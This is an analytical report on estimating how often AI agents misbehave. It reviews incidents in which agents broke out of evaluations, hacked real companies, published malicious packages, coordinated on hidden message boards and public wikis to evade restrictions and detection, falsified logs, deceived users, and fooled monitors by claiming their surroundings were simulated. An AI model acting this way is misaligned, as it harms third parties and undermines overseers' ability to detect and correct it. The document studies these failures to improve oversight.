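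Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from such a sample by estimating how likely each request was to produce the unwanted behavior. Two requests may both receive harmless answers even though one had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. The rule of three counts them the same. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability, and they can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

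They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a few decades of records. The highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to grow predictably with sample size. If P is the highest probability among n requests, then −ln P shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 2-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 7-in-10-million chance. Then −ln P falls from about 20 to about 14.2, which is 0.71 times as large. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 5 for a million requests, so the riskiest of those would have about a 0.7% chance of producing a harmful answer. The developer could make this estimate from 1,000 requests without seeing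 any harmful answers.

In the experiments, the forecasts could predict the appearance of several unwanted behaviors, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, at up to a thousand times the number of requests tested. This is much more informative than only recording that the tests found no misbehavior, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would require extrapolating to a million times the sample size.

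The method also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. It cannot account for a new permission or a group of users trying to provoke the behavior. It doesn't help much when the danger comes from something missing from the sample, such as an exposed password. An agent's run may also have thousands of steps and many routes to the same harm, so probabilities are much harder to calculate for a run than for a single answer.

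Developers can also replay past conversations, an approach OpenAI explored in work published in 2026. They take a real conversation with an earlier model, remove that model's reply, and have the new model answer instead. Because the requests come from real users, the new model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and the mix of requests is close to what it will receive after release.

But the rule of three still applies, so 100,000 clean replays would be compatible with 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. Long agent tasks are also hard to replay. Once the new model runs a different command from the old one, the stored record no longer contains the computer's response, so the developer has to simulate it. Past conversations also can't include jobs that people will give an agent only once it can do them.

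### Misbehavior on a stage

People can also read too much into tests that do find misbehavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers often attributed human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The paper argues that studies of scheming have the same weaknesses and calls for more rigorous methods.

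In one of DeepMind's simulated scenarios, a Gemini model had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and it sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs. An automated investigator then changed the scenario one piece at a time. When it removed a sentence about "wiping model weights", the rate fell to 0.2%. The 6.2% figure would therefore overstate the model's rate of sabotage in spreadsheet work about thirtyfold, even when the spreadsheet recommends replacing it. The rate fell further when the investigator removed language that called the model a powerful agent in a sandbox.

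*Gram* reports the same pattern more broadly. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing nudges toward misbehavior tended to reduce sabotage to near zero. In many of the cases that remained in the original scenarios, the model had recognized that the setup was fictional and played the part of a misaligned AI. Some testing methods encourage this role-playing. Petri, the auditing tool on which Gram builds, sometimes writes misaligned reasoning as the start of the model's response. If a model with no harmful goals would continue such a response as readily as a model with them, the result doesn't show which kind of model was tested.

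*AutoHoney* also supports the skeptics. Models given a goal through their instructions or through planted documents schemed at substantial rates, even when the goal was to promote mechanical pencils. Having a goal mattered more than which goal it was. The models are very unlikely to have cared about mechanical pencils beforehand, so these experiments measure what a model will do for a goal someone has given it, not whether it has goals of its own.

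When asked how much of Gram's result depended on such trigger phrases, a DeepMind researcher replied that a model too sensitive to them is effectively misaligned anyway. "Humanity will not succeed in avoiding all trigger phrases if they are there," the researcher wrote. Someone running a real company may well tell an agent that it is powerful or that a newer model will replace it. If the agent then sabotages the budget, the company loses just as much even if the agent was only playing a role.

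That reply is convincing about the potential for harm, but it doesn't answer the objection about rates. Staged tests can measure how an agent responds to triggering conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in real work. A developer would need to know both to estimate how often the agent would misbehave there.

A different response to the skeptics is that waiting for stronger evidence has its own risks. Kovařík and colleagues argue against setting scheming aside until there is more evidence that it is an immediate problem, because nobody knows whether people would notice scheming when it first occurred, and solutions might take a long time to develop. This argument justifies the research, but it doesn't make any particular experiment more convincing.

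Doubts about artificial settings apply to clean results as well. If the fictitious company is a reason to dismiss the blackmail by Opus 4, it is also a reason to doubt later models' clean scores in the same scenario. The objection applies less to Gemini's clean record in DeepMind's real codebases, because the work was close to what the models would do in practice.

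## What developers found in their own records

Developers also store transcripts of runs that nobody set up to provoke misbehavior. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its archive for similar behavior, and by the following day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest dated from April. In June, Anthropic could have sincerely said that it knew of no such case, although the evidence was already in its archive.

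### Three searches at Anthropic

All of Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a piece of secret information. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, knew this.

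The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents occurred in six of these runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

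Anthropic notified the three organizations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing, so a count based on victims' complaints would still have been zero. The public registry's security systems automatically removed the malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its own transcripts.

The July search was incomplete. Anthropic had wanted to disclose quickly and used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts the agent had missed. The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to abort, but the command didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then got into a machine belonging to an unrelated third party,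 gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

No reviewer had seen the January transcript, so none had misjudged it. If a search covers a fraction c of the relevant transcripts, and its reviewers recognize a fraction s of the cases in them, it finds c × s of all cases. Reviewers who recognize 95% of the cases they see but receive only 60% of the transcripts will find 57% of all cases. Planting fake cases among the transcripts under review measures only s. To measure c as well, someone would have to plant them in the archive before anyone chose which transcripts to review.

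The last search had much wider coverage. Anthropic collected about 481 million transcripts, including everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and training runs. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

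### What the last search supports

The archive of 481 million transcripts contains seven runs that went wrong, and many of the others probably had no way to reach a real system, so the rule of three can't be used to conclude that fewer than one run in 160 million goes wrong. The scan's null result covers only further incidents, and how many of those it could have missed depends on its sensitivity, not on the size of the archive. The scan recovered four known incidents, which can't rule out a sensitivity as low as 47%. At that sensitivity, it could plausibly have missed four more.

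A method from ecology gives a more optimistic answer. To estimate how many fish live in a pond, ecologists mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in a second catch. The July search found three incidents, and the last search found four, including those three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would leave none to find. But the method assumes that the two catches are independent, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the last search. An incident that was hard for both searches to find also wouldn't affect the estimate.

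The four incidents also came from one partner's exercises, which is an extreme case of clustering. Suppose 20 other environments had also given a model live internet access and a task it couldn't finish, and none had produced a break-in. The ceiling on the share of such environments that produce break-ins would then be about 14%, no matter how many transcripts the 20 had generated.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than to four independent model failures. The outlet had earlier reported three breaches at three labs involving the same vendor. If it is right, the incidents provide less evidence about Claude's general behavior than four separate cases would. But closing the faulty environment would then offer little reassurance about what a model would do in the next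 faulty one.

The last search was also narrower than its size suggests. Its first pass dropped transcripts that showed no sign of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that deleted records inside a sealed network. The severity threshold also excluded lesser cases, some of which did occur. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that in recent evaluations in the company's own sandboxes, models had used various misconfigurations, but none had broken out of a sandbox or compromised an outside system.

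Other organizations also hold records of Claude's behavior. On 27 July, while Anthropic was notifying the affected companies, Mythos 5 was partway through several days of unauthorized activity against real people and organizations during a test at AISI. AISI found this incident through its own monitoring, and it is not one of Anthropic's four.

Even so, the last search is good evidence that Anthropic's archive doesn't contain dozens of comparable break-ins. If the archive contained 20, a scan that caught only a third of such cases would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of missing them all. The search is much weaker evidence about what Claude does for customers, because the material Anthropic lists comes mostly from its own testing and training.

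### Audits and monitors

Anthropic got no warning of the incidents from the pre-release audits, partly because it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. By spring it was monitoring its internal coding agents, but it had focused less on evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments. After evaluations, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so even a random 10% sample would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six.

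Anthropic later tested whether its existing safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. Its cyber classifiers block hacking in released models. Auto mode checks a coding agent's actions before they run, and an offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Cyber classifiers | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | 66% | Would have missed it (about 1% of actions flagged) |
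| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | 55% | Would have caught it (about 50% flagged) |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked it | 7% | Would have caught it |

The offline monitor would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the model's actions as permissible. Access to a model's reasoning usually makes a monitor more sensitive, but here the monitor flagged about 1% of actions with the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the messages, actions and results.

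The monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. If an agent explains away its misbehavior, a clean report from a monitor that relies on the agent's account is very weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

The cyber classifiers' perfect score is weak evidence that they can detect misbehavior, because they reacted to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, and would have reacted the same way to runs in which nothing went wrong. Given only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking evaluations because they raise so many flags.

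### From operational failure to misalignment

When Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure, it relied partly on the behavior of the internal research model, the newest of the three, which had stopped on its own after recognizing a real target. The company took "cautious optimism" from the facts of the case but warned against reading much into three isolated incidents.

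By 31 August Anthropic was describing both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models seemed to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the problem was misalignment.

Experiments on the stored transcripts had changed the developer's view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear sign that it was treating the evidence as real. The researchers also reran the model from two early points with stronger evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge this but went ahead about as often as before.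 Only an explicit statement that the host was live and public stopped it from publishing the package as planned.

The most encouraging observation in July, the research model's decision to stop, was a poor reason for optimism. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5% of reruns, so the original outcome had been lucky.

The reruns in these experiments begin partway through a transcript, so a model may simply continue the bad behavior already there. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, and the main finding about Mythos 5 is such a comparison, so it seems fairly solid. However, the finding doesn't show deliberate deceit, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

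Someone counting alignment failures in Anthropic's publications could have recorded none at the end of July and at least three in September, from the same runs. The incidents can be described as failures of both containment and alignment. They wouldn't have happened if the environment had been sealed as intended, but a better-behaved model wouldn't have attacked real companies even in an unsealed environment.

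### How unlikely is "unlikely in ordinary use"?

Anthropic believes such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and released models have additional safeguards. This is a prediction rather than the result of searching ordinary use and finding no cases. The company's own simulations only partly support the prediction.

In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These were hacking exercises, so the results are compatible with Anthropic's claim. But Anthropic also gave models tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system administration that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus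 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Three of the four models therefore tried to cross the boundary in some runs without being told to attack anything.

Ordinary work can also produce this combination, as when the accounting firm's agent had a deadline and a full disk. Nobody knows how often it does. Suppose that one task in 10,000 can't be finished within its limits, and that an agent tries to cross them in 15% of those cases. At a company running a million tasks a day, there would be 15 attempts a day, even if Anthropic is right that the behavior is unlikely on any particular task.

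The real figure could be far lower. Anthropic's automated tester was trying to elicit misbehavior, and the models that took severely harmful actions in the hacking simulation had correctly said that their surroundings were fake. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task in a hacking evaluation. In preliminary experiments, it found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and instructions of a released product. A hundredfold reduction would turn 15 attempts a day into about one a week.

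Anthropic's training records are less reassuring. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified doing something reckless, dishonest or destructive by saying that the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes involved mock websites and applications, and in some the intended solution was unavailable. The model guessed large numbers of passwords, made up data and, in one case, paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. The model was right that the websites were fake, so nobody lost money. But buying a ticket is an ordinary task, and a model that can't reliably tell a real website from a mock one might do the same with a real card.

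### Ten weeks of signals at OpenAI

Anthropic had several months of unread transcripts, whereas people at OpenAI saw signs of misbehavior but did not connect them. On 12 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run needed a missing file and left a note on an internal software distribution service asking other agents for it. OpenAI had intended these agents to work alone. Other agents found similar notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board.

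The record of what people noticed runs as follows.

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed an agent using the message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | Leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn what it meant |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
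| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage, and an investigation found that agents had gained administrator control of the service | OpenAI made repairs and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the same service | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

By 8 July agents had rebuilt the message board, and from 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, ten weeks after the first note, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already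 replaced two of them.

OpenAI had traces of the misbehavior throughout this period, and people examined them at several points, but the company failed to recognize and escalate the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who responded to the July outage were not aware of the message board or its significance, although a team elsewhere in the company had seen agents using it more than a month earlier. If those leaders had said in early July that they knew of no agents communicating without permission, they would have been sincere, but other employees could have corrected them.

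Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for parts of the company's security monitoring tool. An agent that used such credentials to silence the tool could have prevented the next alert, which would make the lack of an alert weaker evidence that no misbehavior had occurred.

### The scale of the incident

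Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and declined to take part. However, over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for several hours before the attack joined it.

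A catalogue of incidents would probably list this as one entry. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and AISI's single incident involved ten. A count of incidents can therefore stay low while the number of misbehaving agents rises into the hundreds. To estimate how often agents misbehave, a company has to count both the runs with misbehavior and the total number of runs.

METR also found that agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The falsification was small in scale as far as METR could tell, but it couldn't rule out having missed better-hidden cases. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and a company that relies on its transcripts to show that nothing happened would need to know which is right.

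For its report, METR did not search for other incidents or examine whether the misbehavior was part of a wider pattern. Its agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, and the researchers looked almost entirely at activity from 7 July onward. Because there were more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, they also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

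### Routine monitoring and where it stopped

Before the incident, OpenAI already routinely monitored the reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs and in a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work. Unlike a search that begins after a scandal, continuous monitoring covers a known share of the work, so the company can compare the number of alerts with the number of runs and notice when the ratio changes.

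But these monitors did not cover the evaluations in which agents attacked Hugging Face. A month without serious alerts would have been evidence about the coding agents, but not about a hacking evaluation elsewhere in the company. Anthropic's monitoring had a similar gap. Both companies had concentrated on employees' everyday use of agents, but the worst incidents happened in tests, where models ran with fewer safeguards and sometimes had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

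OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so the test is weaker evidence that they would catch other kinds of misbehavior.

OpenAI learned more when it applied the improved monitors to older records, reviewing millions of runs from past training and evaluations. It found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. It also found rare earlier cases of agents improvising ways to communicate. OpenAI already had these records, but it could measure the trend only after people knew what to look for.

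### The UK institute's hour

AISI responded much faster to its own incident. Within minutes of the alert on the morning of 28 July, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity. They found the malicious code it had submitted, declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

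OpenAI's alert on 27 June had also led responders to the right evaluation, so the responses differed in what people did next. At AISI, reviewers looked at what the agent was doing, found an attack on outsiders and stopped the runs. Timing may also have helped. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident only a week earlier, so anyone running a hacking test had reason to take strange network traffic seriously.

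AISI responded quickly once it noticed the agent, but the activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected the agent only because the agent's traffic was conspicuous, so a quieter agent might have continued for longer. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behavior that nobody noticed at the time, which is sensible because the lack of alerts was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

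Because the test was small and AISI reviewed all of it, the results give a rough misbehavior rate for each model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | Ceiling of about 7% |

The five other models had no recorded incidents, but 44 runs are too few to show that they would behave much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind.

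Across all models, one AISI run in 12 went wrong, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's July search. Most of this nearly 2,000-fold difference probably comes from what the two organizations counted. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access and a hard task, and in some runs the instructions misled the agent into believing it couldn't succeed within the rules. Anthropic counted every run in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, even if Claude had no reason to try. Anthropic's low rate therefore doesn't show that Claude would behave well under conditions like AISI's.

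### Recent months are the least complete

The time from the start of the misbehavior to its recognition by the organization running the agents varied widely.

| Incident | Misbehavior began | Organization recognized it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| Anthropic's other three incidents | April or later | 24 July | Up to about three months |
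| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days |
| AISI's hacking test | 25 July | 28 July | Three days |

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with recent weeks of an outbreak, because some people who are already ill don't yet appear in the statistics. They adjust the latest figures upward based on past reporting delays. A developer could treat a count of zero similarly. If only half of its past incidents had come to light within three months, a search at the end of a quarter would have a sensitivity of at most 50% for that quarter. The table can't supply the correct adjustment, because it includes only incidents that someone has found and so misses any with longer delays.

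## What outsiders found in public

People outside the AI companies can't search a developer's archive, but some misbehavior leaves traces that anyone can read. Users post screenshots of agents that ignored them, developers describe incidents in their own publications, and agents sometimes write on other people's websites. Outsiders searched all three kinds of trace in 2026, but some of these searches were much more likely than others to find the most serious cases.

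### Complaints on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London, collected posts from the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A post qualified if it mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, told to keep borderline posts, then removed the clearly irrelevant ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest, including the text in screenshots, and scored each post from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5, left out experiments, and merged posts about the same event.

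| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts kept by the first screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports (score of 5 or more) | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The score measures the strength of the evidence more than the seriousness of the harm. A claim without a transcript or screenshot gets at most 2. A 5 requires clear evidence of behavior that looks misaligned or covert, and scheming or something related to it must be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. A 9 requires unambiguous evidence of a strategic, hidden plan. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would have cut the count to 182.

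In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular software library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The evidence for this case is better than a screenshot because Shambaugh wrote his own account and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which didn't call for such an attack.

To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their average rating at 0.77. The comparison slightly favors Claude, because an average of two ratings contains less random error than a single rating. Raters can also agree and be wrong, for instance if they all believe the same forged screenshot.

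A sample of 52 is also too small to reveal a low rate of false alarms. Even a perfect score on 52 irrelevant posts would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. If Claude gave a 5 to just one irrelevant post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 credible reports would be mistakes. The check also didn't measure how many real cases the search terms and the first screening missed, so nobody knows the sensitivity of the whole process.

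Merging duplicate posts caused smaller errors. One incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts. The software combined six unrelated cases of Claude deleting data, and the researchers separated them by hand. They also separated five posts about the coding service Replit, although they described two of the five as later reports of events already on the list.

### A fivefold rise

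CLTR found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Incidents grew by about 47% a month according to a statistical model, or about 27% after adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post. More complaining about AI therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole rise.

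More use of agents could explain the rise in incidents. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents would rise fivefold even if agents misbehaved at the same rate. Several widely used agents came out during those months, including the open-source framework OpenClaw. CLTR had no count of the interactions in which a model could have misbehaved and didn't, and says it can't track changes in models' propensity to scheme. Users may also have learned to post clearer transcripts, so that more reports met the threshold.

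CLTR now runs the search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 so far in 2026. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) led with the increase from June to July. But the remaining 1,200 incidents imply an average of at least 200 in the other months, so June's count was unusually low.

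The later figures may not be comparable with the original study's. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that the observatory considers the latest two months the highest on record. But July's count of 306 is below the 319 the study found in its final 32 days, so the observatory has probably changed how it counts. It also acknowledges that its figures depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to post. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July may have made users more willing to post.

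Software developers posted most of this year's cases, according to Eastern Eye. If an agent deletes a programmer's files, the incident therefore has a fair chance of being counted. The chance is much lower if an agent deletes an accounting firm's payroll records, because the firm has to consider how its clients would react.

### Could the search have found the worst cases?

The X study found no catastrophic incident and no sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. The second result is almost no evidence that sandbagging is rare, because the posts would have looked much the same if it were common. The search terms included "sandbag", but ordinary users seldom test a model's abilities, and they can't distinguish a deliberately weak answer from an honest failure. Claude also had instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. CLTR itself says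 it found no sandbagging because the behavior is specific to tests.

The study rates harm on a separate scale, on which "catastrophic" means that the consequences are global and irrecoverable. Everyone would have known about such an event without searching X. It is therefore well established that none has occurred, but the study adds little to the evidence.

The more important question is whether the study would have found a serious, hidden incident short of global catastrophe. Users only post screenshots of behavior they notice, so the study would miss an agent that successfully hides its actions. Anthropic's January 2026 break-in happened in the middle of the study period, but during a hacking exercise with no customer watching, so the study had almost no chance of finding it.

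Public posts are much better evidence against a claim that no incidents have occurred than for one. According to one post, Claude wrote a message approving its own release of a website, then said the user had written it. Another appears to show OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, recognizing that it had permission only to read files, then writing one anyway. A third describes an agent that failed to start Claude Opus as requested and pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

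CLTR judged authenticity mostly from the posts themselves, with further research in some cases, so most of the 698 are credible allegations rather than verified cases. Even if 90% were fake or mistaken, the remaining 70 or so would be enough to show that agents sometimes deceive users or break their limits in ordinary work, but not to estimate how often. The most harmful cases are also hard to interpret. For example, Claude Code deleted an online service's entire infrastructure, including two and a half years of student work, but CLTR accepts that poor understanding may explain such deletions better than a hidden aim would.

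### Where METR's cases came from

METR built its catalogue of 44 incidents for a risk assessment in February and March 2026, and has updated it since. Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own tests. It picked the ones it found most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating. Companies shared two other cases anonymously, and the rest came from public documents.

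Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. No other developer had any, but a company can have no public cases because it published nothing. These counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more than other developers' models.

None of the 44 incidents involved an agent effectively erasing the evidence, so the rule of three would put a ceiling of about 7% on the share of incidents that do. But the rule assumes that every incident is equally likely to enter the catalogue. Suppose there were 100 incidents, and the agent erased the evidence in 12 of them. If half of the other 88 reached METR, the catalogue would contain 44 ordinary cases. If each erased case had a 2% chance of reaching METR, there would be a 78% chance that none did. The catalogue would then look as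 it does now, even though the true share was 12%.

The catalogue still provides some evidence about whether agents erase their logs, because concealment can be more or less thorough. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its limits and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. If agents were regularly erasing their logs, one would also expect to see many clumsy attempts. OpenAI has reported agents trying to alter their run records, so such attempts do occur. Many agents may lack access to where the final logs are stored.

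METR's caveat that companies might have missed severe incidents was justified. Anthropic's January break-in had already happened when METR made its assessment, but Anthropic didn't yet know about it. METR also warned that public descriptions often contained too little information to grade properly.

### A message board on a German wiki

The next discovery came from DseWiki, a little-visited German-language wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September 2026) that agents had turned the wiki into a message board, where they exchanged ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and avoid detection. Reuters put the number of edits at more than 15,000. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to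 escape their sandbox on public wiki* gives 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names that the agents had chosen for themselves.

The agents apparently had permission to read the web but not to post on it. Web software normally uses one kind of request to fetch a page and another to submit changes, and OpenAI's system blocked most requests of the second kind. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that DseWiki's old software treated the two alike, so an agent could save an edit by opening a specially written web address.

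The main dates come from Willison's account, Reuters and a German report, Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki's practice page |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up |
| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
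| 19 June | Agents notice that someone is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and make backups with names starting with "ZZZ" |
| 21 June | Someone using an OpenAI internet address visits the wiki |
| 22 June | The posting stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the posts |

A moderator had seen and deleted these posts within ten days of the first one. Many of the posters called themselves agents, and about half used names suggesting a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but the public heard nothing about them until September. Thousands of strange links probably looked like spam to a volunteer looking after an old wiki.

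The researchers who recognized the activity, including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, had no inside information. After the Hugging Face attack, they searched the internet for evidence of other agents. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, which types of software might accept changes through requests meant only for reading. Its answer included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it listed DseWiki's software second among the wikis. The evidence had been public for three months, but finding it required a good guess about where agents with restricted access would leave messages.

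These agents were answering research questions, whereas most of the serious incidents disclosed over the summer happened in hacking tests. The case therefore weakens the argument that agents break their limits only when told to attack something. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that such behavior may not be confined to security testing. The case doesn't show how agents behave when customers use them, because the activity seems to have been part of OpenAI's training and evaluation.

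### Who ran the agents?

At first the link to OpenAI was circumstantial. Anyone can create an account called "OpenAIResearcher". ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* gives more weight to the way the agents shared tactics and made backups. That behavior is good evidence that coordinating agents made the edits, but another company's agents might have done the same. The researchers also saw OpenAI employees visit repeatedly after the episode, which is harder to explain if the agents belonged to someone else.

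The day after publication, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It also promised a framework for reporting misaligned behavior. The acknowledgment made DseWiki a verified case under the definition used here.

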